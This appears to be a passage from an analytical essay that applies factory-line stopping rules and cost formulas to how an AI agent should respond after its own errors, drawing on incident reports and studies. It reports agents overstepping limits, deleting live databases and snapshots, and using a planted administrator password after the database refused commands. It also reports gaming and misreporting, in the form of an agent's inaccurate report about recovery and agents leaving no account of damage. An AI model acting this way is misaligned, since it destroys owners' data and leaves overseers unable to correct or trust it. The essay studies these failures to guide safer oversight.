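The length of the repair matters because a stop idles everyone on the stopped section. If *n* people stand idle for *t* minutes, the stop uses *nt* minutes of labour. If an off-line repair would take *R* minutes of labour, stopping uses less only when *t* is less than *R*/*n*. For a repair that would take 30 minutes off the line, stopping a segment of 33 people saves labour only if the stop lasts less than about 55 seconds. For an undivided line of 285 people, the limit is about six seconds.

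Shin and Min cite a rule of thumb that off-line repairs cost ten times as much as repairs on the line. If that is right, the saving on the repair alone justifies a stop only while fewer than about ten people are idle. When a stop idles a segment of 33 people, most of the benefit has to come from the defects it prevents.

Whether stopping the line prevents further defects depends on the fault. In *Quality and Quantity Modeling of a Production Line* (2004), Kim and Gershwin separated one-off defects from persistent ones. A one-off defect comes from chance variation, such as a change in humidity, and doesn't make the next part more likely to be bad, so they wrote that there is "no reason to stop". A persistent defect comes from a change in the machine, such as a broken tool, and most or all later parts will be bad until someone repairs it. They argue that Toyota's rule implicitly assumes persistent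 faults.

For persistent faults, Gershwin (2007), in *Quality and Quantity*, gives a formula for a single machine. Leaving ordinary breakdowns aside, the number of good parts per hour is

*μ* / (1 + *g*/*r* + *g*/*f*),

where *μ* is the machine's speed, *g* is how often a fault begins, 1/*f* is the average time until someone detects it and 1/*r* is the average time to repair it. Suppose a machine makes 60 parts an hour, develops a fault after every ten hours of good running and takes half an hour to repair. If people notice the fault after six minutes, the machine averages about 57 good parts an hour. If they take a whole eight-hour shift, it averages 32. A minute saved in noticing the fault is worth exactly as much as a minute saved in repairing it, which is a good argument for an early signal even when the repair is slow.

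### The human cases side by side

The factory models cover the cost of a halt, how long the repair takes and whether the fault repeats. The human cases add conditions that are mostly settled in a car plant, such as who has the right to decide.

| Condition | Crooked bolt at Georgetown | Missing linen in a hospital | Google's cluster outage | Knight's endless orders | GitLab's deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
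| Harm per minute if work continues | None while the car is within reach | Small, but another unit runs short | Customers in Europe can't create clusters | About $10 million | Total loss within seconds |
| Cost per minute of a halt | About one car, less with buffers | A patient waits for care | Halting the service would also hit working clusters | About $12,000 in revenue | Nothing for stopping the command; closing the site shuts out all users |
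| Time until help arrives | Seconds | Uncertain | Minutes for some colleagues, over an hour for the senior engineer | Staff were there, but had no clear instructions | Minutes |
| Reversibility | Full | Full | Service returns, lost time doesn't | Very little | Partial: six hours of data lost |
| Knowledge of the cause | Usually clear at the station | The nurse doesn't know why | None for hours | None during trading | Exact: he had typed the command |
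| Authority over what is damaged | The worker may stop the line | The nurse controls care, not the laundry | The team runs the service | Nobody clearly had authority to disconnect | Staff run the database, but users own the content |
| Does the fault repeat? | Perhaps, if the box holds more bad bolts | Yes, on later shifts | Yes, with each new request | Yes, about 1,500 times a second | Only if someone mixes up the servers again |

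Knight is the clearest case for a halt, because a minute of trading cost more than 800 times as much as a minute of closure would have. At Google, stopping the service would have added to the harm, because customers' existing clusters still worked.

GitLab's data loss fits neither norm neatly. The cause was clear, so nobody needed to stop work to find it, but no quick mitigation could bring back the data. Stopping the command, telling colleagues and protecting the remaining copies were worth doing whatever the cause.

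The conditions can also conflict, as they did with Georgetown's bad seats. The fault kept recurring, which favoured stopping the line, but each replacement took too long to wait for.

### Three courses and their expected cost

An agent that has just made an error can stop work, tell the owner, and touch nothing until someone replies. It can instead take one step to stop the damage from spreading, report the error, and then wait. Or it can try to undo the error before telling the owner.

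To compare these courses, let *h* be the harm per minute while the error stands, *d* the cost per minute of pausing the agent's work, and *T* the number of minutes until a person replies. The repair takes *t* minutes and has a chance *e* of making things worse, at a cost of *L*. Containment leaves a share *s* of the harm and has a smaller chance *c* of causing the same loss. The expected costs are then

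halt and wait: (*h* + *d*)*T*

contain and tell: (*sh* + *d*)*T* + *cL*

repair, then tell: (*h* + *d*)*t* + *e*[*L* + (*h* + *d*)*T*].

The last formula includes *T* because a person still has to come if the repair goes wrong. For simplicity, we assume that containment takes effect immediately and that a repair either works or makes things worse.

In the first example, a coding agent has overwritten a settings file in a user's project, and a program is copying the bad file to colleagues' machines. The agent can contain the error by pausing the copying. It can also try to repair the error by restoring what it believes is the latest version of the project, but if that belief is wrong, it will destroy work the user hadn't saved elsewhere.

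In the second, an agent that runs an online shop has changed a setting, and some payments now fail. It can contain the problem by sending most customers to servers that still have the old setting, or it can restore the old setting everywhere, which carries a small risk of taking down the whole shop. All the figures are invented.

| | Coding agent | Agent running a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per minute, *h* | $1 | $200 |
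| Cost per minute of a pause, *d* | $0.50 | $0 |
| Minutes until a reply, *T* | 30 | 15 |
| Minutes to repair, *t* | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the repair makes things worse, *e* | 10% | 5% |
| Loss if it does, *L* | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm left after containment, *s* | 0% | 10% |
| Chance that containment makes things worse, *c* | 1% | 2% |
| Expected cost: halt and wait | $45 | $3,000 |
| Expected cost: contain and tell | $25 | $700 |
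| Expected cost: repair, then tell | $108 | $1,550 |

In both examples, containing the error and telling the owner does the least harm. When there is no safe way to contain the damage, the coding agent should halt and wait, like Toyota's worker, while the agent running the shop should attempt the repair, like Google's engineer.

The number that separates these two cases is the harm per minute. Repairing beats halting when

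*h* + *d* > *eL* / [(1 − *e*)*T* − *t*],

provided that the bracket is positive. For the coding agent, the threshold is $4 a minute, and the error costs only $1.50. For the shop, the threshold is about $82, and the error costs $200. If only a few payments were failing and the harm was $50 a minute, the shop's agent should wait too.

When containment is available, whether to repair first depends most on the chance that the repair will make things worse. The coding agent should repair first only if that chance is below about 2%, and the shop's agent only if it is below about 1.3%. A tested command that restores the previous setting might be safe enough, but a repair an agent has just invented probably won't be.

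Reducing the possible loss also changes the answer. If the coding agent first saves a copy of the user's files, a bad repair might waste $50 of the user's time instead of destroying $1,000 of work. Repairing then costs about $12.50 and containing $15.50. The copy is worth making either way, as long as saving it doesn't overwrite anything someone may want to recover.

A longer wait favors repair only if waiting costs something. If the user has gone to bed and won't reply for eight hours, containment costs $250 at the same rates and repair costs $175, so repair becomes cheaper. But a sleeping user may not need the work before morning. If the pause costs nothing, containment costs $10, and repair costs $150 because of the risk to the user's files.

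These formulas make repair look better than the evidence suggests. Dokme and colleagues found that most models didn't correct an error even when the wrong action had been identified, so many attempted repairs would achieve nothing. The agent would lose time and still need a person's help.

### Why an agent's situation often favours stopping

Pausing a coding agent usually causes little disruption. When a Toyota segment stops, 33 people stand idle, but a paused agent need not keep anyone from working. The agent may not even have to stop all of its own work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that ask a busy person a question and continue with the parts of their task that don't depend on the answer. A purchasing agent, for example, can compare prices while it waits to learn the latest acceptable delivery date.

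After an error, more of the remaining work is in doubt than it seems. If an agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, every other command it planned for that database may rest on the same mistake. It can safely draft an unrelated document, but it shouldn't continue the database work.

An agent also has to choose where to stop. Toyota lets people finish their current job because a half-finished job causes defects, and an agent that stops halfway through rearranging a database could leave it unusable. Many databases let a program group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent can finish or cancel the transaction before halting. If a command that is still running is causing the damage, the agent should stop it at once, as Peterse did.

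Another reason to stop is that the agent diagnosing the error is the one that made it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues publicly reported incidents with AI agents. Of 72 that caused harm in real use, 23 came from acting on the wrong target and 21 from authority that nobody had checked. An agent that has mistaken its target may well try to repair the wrong target too. To find a cause, the researchers rerun the session, or the harmful step, with one element changed and see whether the harm still occurs. They don't accept agents' accounts of their own actions as evidence of a cause.

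An agent that still misunderstands the task can undo a correct repair. In one of Dokme and colleagues' tests, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent continued, and the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

The damaged data usually belongs to someone else, who may know things that the agent can't find out. In February 2026 a coding agent moving DataTalks.Club's systems ran a command to destroy infrastructure, working from an out-of-date record of what existed. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, recount that the agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later because Amazon's support staff had a snapshot that the customer couldn't see. As at PocketOS, the agent couldn't reach the copy that saved the data. Somebody had to ask the host for it, and the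 sooner the owner hears of a deletion, the sooner they can ask.

Owners may also know how easily their own database can recover lost data. Kaya and colleagues let six small AI models work on nine database systems, in tasks where a careless command could destroy data. On Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot by default before it drops or empties a table, no original records were still missing after the researchers tried to recover them. On Valkey, some were still missing in 11% of trials. The researchers' setup partly explains that figure, because each Valkey session began in the live database and the agents sometimes emptied it when they meant to empty the test one. But users also arrange data badly, and an agent that doesn't know what its database keeps after a deletion can't judge whether a repair is safe.

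Having access to data doesn't give an agent the owner's authority over it. In another part of the experiment, the agents had restricted accounts, and the researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, found the password in 70 trials and used it in 20. Across all the models, agents mostly used the password after the database had refused a command. An agent trying hard to undo its own mistake is likely to run into such refusals. It should treat a refusal as a reason to call the owner, who can decide whether the repair is worth the extra access.

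Finally, other copies of the agent may repeat the fault. A worker who fits one bolt badly in a moment of distraction has made what Kim and Gershwin call a one-off defect, so stopping other workers gains little. But 50 copies of one agent run by the same company share a model and probably instructions. If one copy misreads an ambiguous setting, others may well misread it too, so the fault is persistent even though no single copy has made it twice. Stopping the copy that noticed the error leaves the other 49 running, and only someone who hears about the error can stop them.

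An agent may not repeat an error, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation. People can test this by rerunning the task several times on a disposable copy of the data. If the agent makes the same mistake in most of the runs, they should halt the other copies of the agent. If it makes the mistake once in 20 runs, checking the result may be enough.

The damage from a persistent fault also depends on the gap between an agent's work and the first inspection. In Gershwin's model, two machines have a buffer between them, and only the second inspects parts. If the first machine is faster, the buffer is usually nearly full, and by the time an inspection reveals a bad part, everything in the buffer is bad as well. A larger buffer then lowers the output of good parts. A coding agent that writes changes faster than its user can review them creates a similar queue. When the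 user finds the first bad change, the agent should stop adding to the queue, and someone should recheck the changes already in it.

### When an agent has to act first

An agent can do damage much faster than a person can reply, which is a reason to act first only if the damage is still growing. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds. After that, a hurried repair could save nothing more and might have overwritten something recoverable. But an agent that has set off a stream of wrong emails to customers should stop it without waiting for a reply, because a minute's delay means more wrong emails.

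Stopping the emails is containment, and it requires much less knowledge than a repair. The agent only has to know how to stop them and that stopping them is safe. To repair the error, it would also have to know why the emails were wrong, which customers need an apology and whether the right message has already gone out. A shop's order confirmations can wait an hour, but a hospital's warnings to its staff can't, so an agent should have instructions beforehand about which emails it can safely stop.

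Help may also be hours away, because a person who supervises agents may be asleep or in a meeting, whereas Toyota's team leader arrives in seconds. Wang and colleagues represent this by giving the person a fixed chance of being available in each period. If a shop's engineer checks messages in one five-minute period out of 20, the average wait is 100 minutes. In the shop example, repair becomes better than containment at that average wait, because the 10% of harm that containment leaves accumulates until the engineer responds.

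Before an error occurs, a company can shorten the wait by arranging for an on-call engineer to be paged, or reduce the harm of waiting by giving the agent better ways to contain the error. It can also write and test a repair that the agent may use on its own.

For an agent running a live service, mitigating first is often the better rule, as long as the mitigation was prepared in advance. For a coding agent on somebody's project, stopping the line fits better, but the team leader isn't a few steps away, so the agent has to leave things in a state that will stay safe until someone comes.

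### Telling people at once

Under the mitigate-first norm, people have some excuse for putting off explanations, because a human responder has limited attention and writing a clear message can easily take up a minute of it at the worst time.

An agent has much less excuse for delaying the message. It can usually send one in a single step without losing its place in the repair. If a destructive command is still running, the agent should stop it first, which also takes only a step or so. After that, waiting several minutes to send the message is hard to justify, because it saves so little time.

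Agents that leave their report until the end may never send it. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, an agent had 15 turns to finish its task. In at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, and in most of these it had run out of turns before reporting. The models were small and the researchers chose the turn limit, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere. But agents in real use also run out of time, money or permitted steps, and an agent struggling with a repair is especially likely to do so.

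Telling people early also makes *T* start sooner. In the shop example, suppose a repair takes 40 minutes and has a 5% chance of making things worse. An agent that reported the error at the start would save an average of $400 by not adding those 40 minutes to the wait for help. For a two-minute repair, the average saving is only $20. The larger benefit may be that somebody reads the message and replies that the repair is a bad idea.

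A better excuse for delay is that an early report may be wrong, as the Replit agent's was about recovery. An agent can avoid this by reporting what it did and observed, and leaving the diagnosis for later. A useful first message might be: "At 14:02 I ran a reset on the live database. Its tables are now empty. I have stopped, and I haven't checked the backups." The owner can easily verify each statement and knows that the backups still need to be checked.

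All of this assumes the agent can reach someone. Some agents can communicate only by finishing their task and returning a result. Their owners have to supply the equivalent of Toyota's cord, which could be as simple as a command that sends a text message.

### Asking permission

Asking for permission takes longer than reporting because the agent has to wait for an answer. Wang and colleagues assign separate costs to interrupting the person, the time the person takes to answer, and each period in which the task remains unfinished. A report that needs no answer has only the interruption cost. In the coding example, waiting half an hour for permission costs $15 in lost time, while the message costs almost nothing. In the shop, every minute the owner spends thinking costs $200 unless the agent has contained the problem.

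An agent that delays its report because it doesn't want to wait for permission has confused the decision to report with the decision to act. It can tell the owner immediately and still go ahead with a mitigation it is authorized to use. Dokme and colleagues also separated these two decisions in their scoring.

Asking the owner first is worth the delay when they might reasonably say no. If a database has lost six hours of work, some owners will want the old copy restored at once, while others will want to search for a newer one first. An agent that restores the old copy without asking makes that choice for them, and may overwrite data a recovery expert could have used. The agent has less reason to ask before undoing its own last change to a shop's settings, because hardly any owner would object and it can change the setting again.

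The owner can also give permission in advance. Aviation law does this for pilots in an emergency, and a company can do it for an agent by listing the repairs it may make alone, on which systems and up to what size. The owner can then decide without time pressure, and the agent doesn't have to wait for approval during each incident.

An agent can also save time by announcing a repair and a deadline, then going ahead unless someone objects. This resembles Toyota's cord, where a pull stops the line unless someone cancels it. But Toyota's default holds the car where people can still fix it. If a repair could destroy data, the safe default when nobody answers is to wait, so an agent should use a deadline only for steps it can undo.

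Before it asks a question, an agent may be able to look for the answer, for instance by checking whether a backup exists. Wang and colleagues give a formula for when to stop looking. If the answer is in the available records with probability *p*, and one search finds it with probability *α* when it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

*pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ].

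With *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. The agent can send its question while it keeps searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

The model assumes that a successful search gives the right answer and that the agent can tell. That is an optimistic assumption about an agent that has just made a mistake. An agent that finds no backup may have missed one, and a backup it does find may be older than it looks.

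### If nobody reads the reports

The main objection to early reports is that people stop reading them. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, recommends that agents keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum because users have little tolerance for them. A developer whose ten agents each report every misspelled file name will soon mute them all and miss the message about the database.

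Nobody at Knight had the job of answering the 97 emails that were ignored, so they support the objection less than they seem to. Georgetown's workers made far more calls. At 5,000 pulls a day, a team leader with four or five workers received roughly 20 calls a shift, and the system worked because answering them was a large part of the leader's job. Ten agents that each reported two errors a day would also send a developer 20 reports, but the developer has other work to do.

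Part of the answer is to interrupt people less often than Toyota does. A slip in an unused draft needs no report. If the error has changed something other people rely on, but the harm is small and has stopped, an entry in a log that the owner reads daily may be enough. The agent should interrupt someone when harm is continuing, data may be lost, or other copies of the agent may be making the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues find that people accept interruptions more readily when the matter is urgent, so reserving the urgent channel for such cases should help people trust it.

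But the agent that made the error is a poor judge of how serious it was. The PocketOS agent would presumably have graded its deletion as routine, because it had misidentified the disk as part of the test system. Some of the grading should therefore use facts that other software can check, such as whether a command deleted records from a live database. Virginia Mason avoided a similar problem by accepting every alert and grading it afterwards.

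A company can also arrange for someone to answer urgent messages first. Wang and colleagues show that the best question to answer next depends on all the questions that are waiting, so agents can't settle the order by each ranking only its own questions. Their method for coordinating the questions reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Most of this evidence comes from 864 simulated cases, and all of it concerns missing information, where a late answer delays the work. After an error, a late answer can also increase the damage, so the order probably matters more.

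None of these measures helps if one person supervises more agents than anyone could follow. The reply time *T* then becomes the time until that person happens to look, which might be a day. The company could let its agents repair more errors alone, but this would suit only errors with a tested remedy. For other errors, it needs fewer agents or more people to answer the agents.
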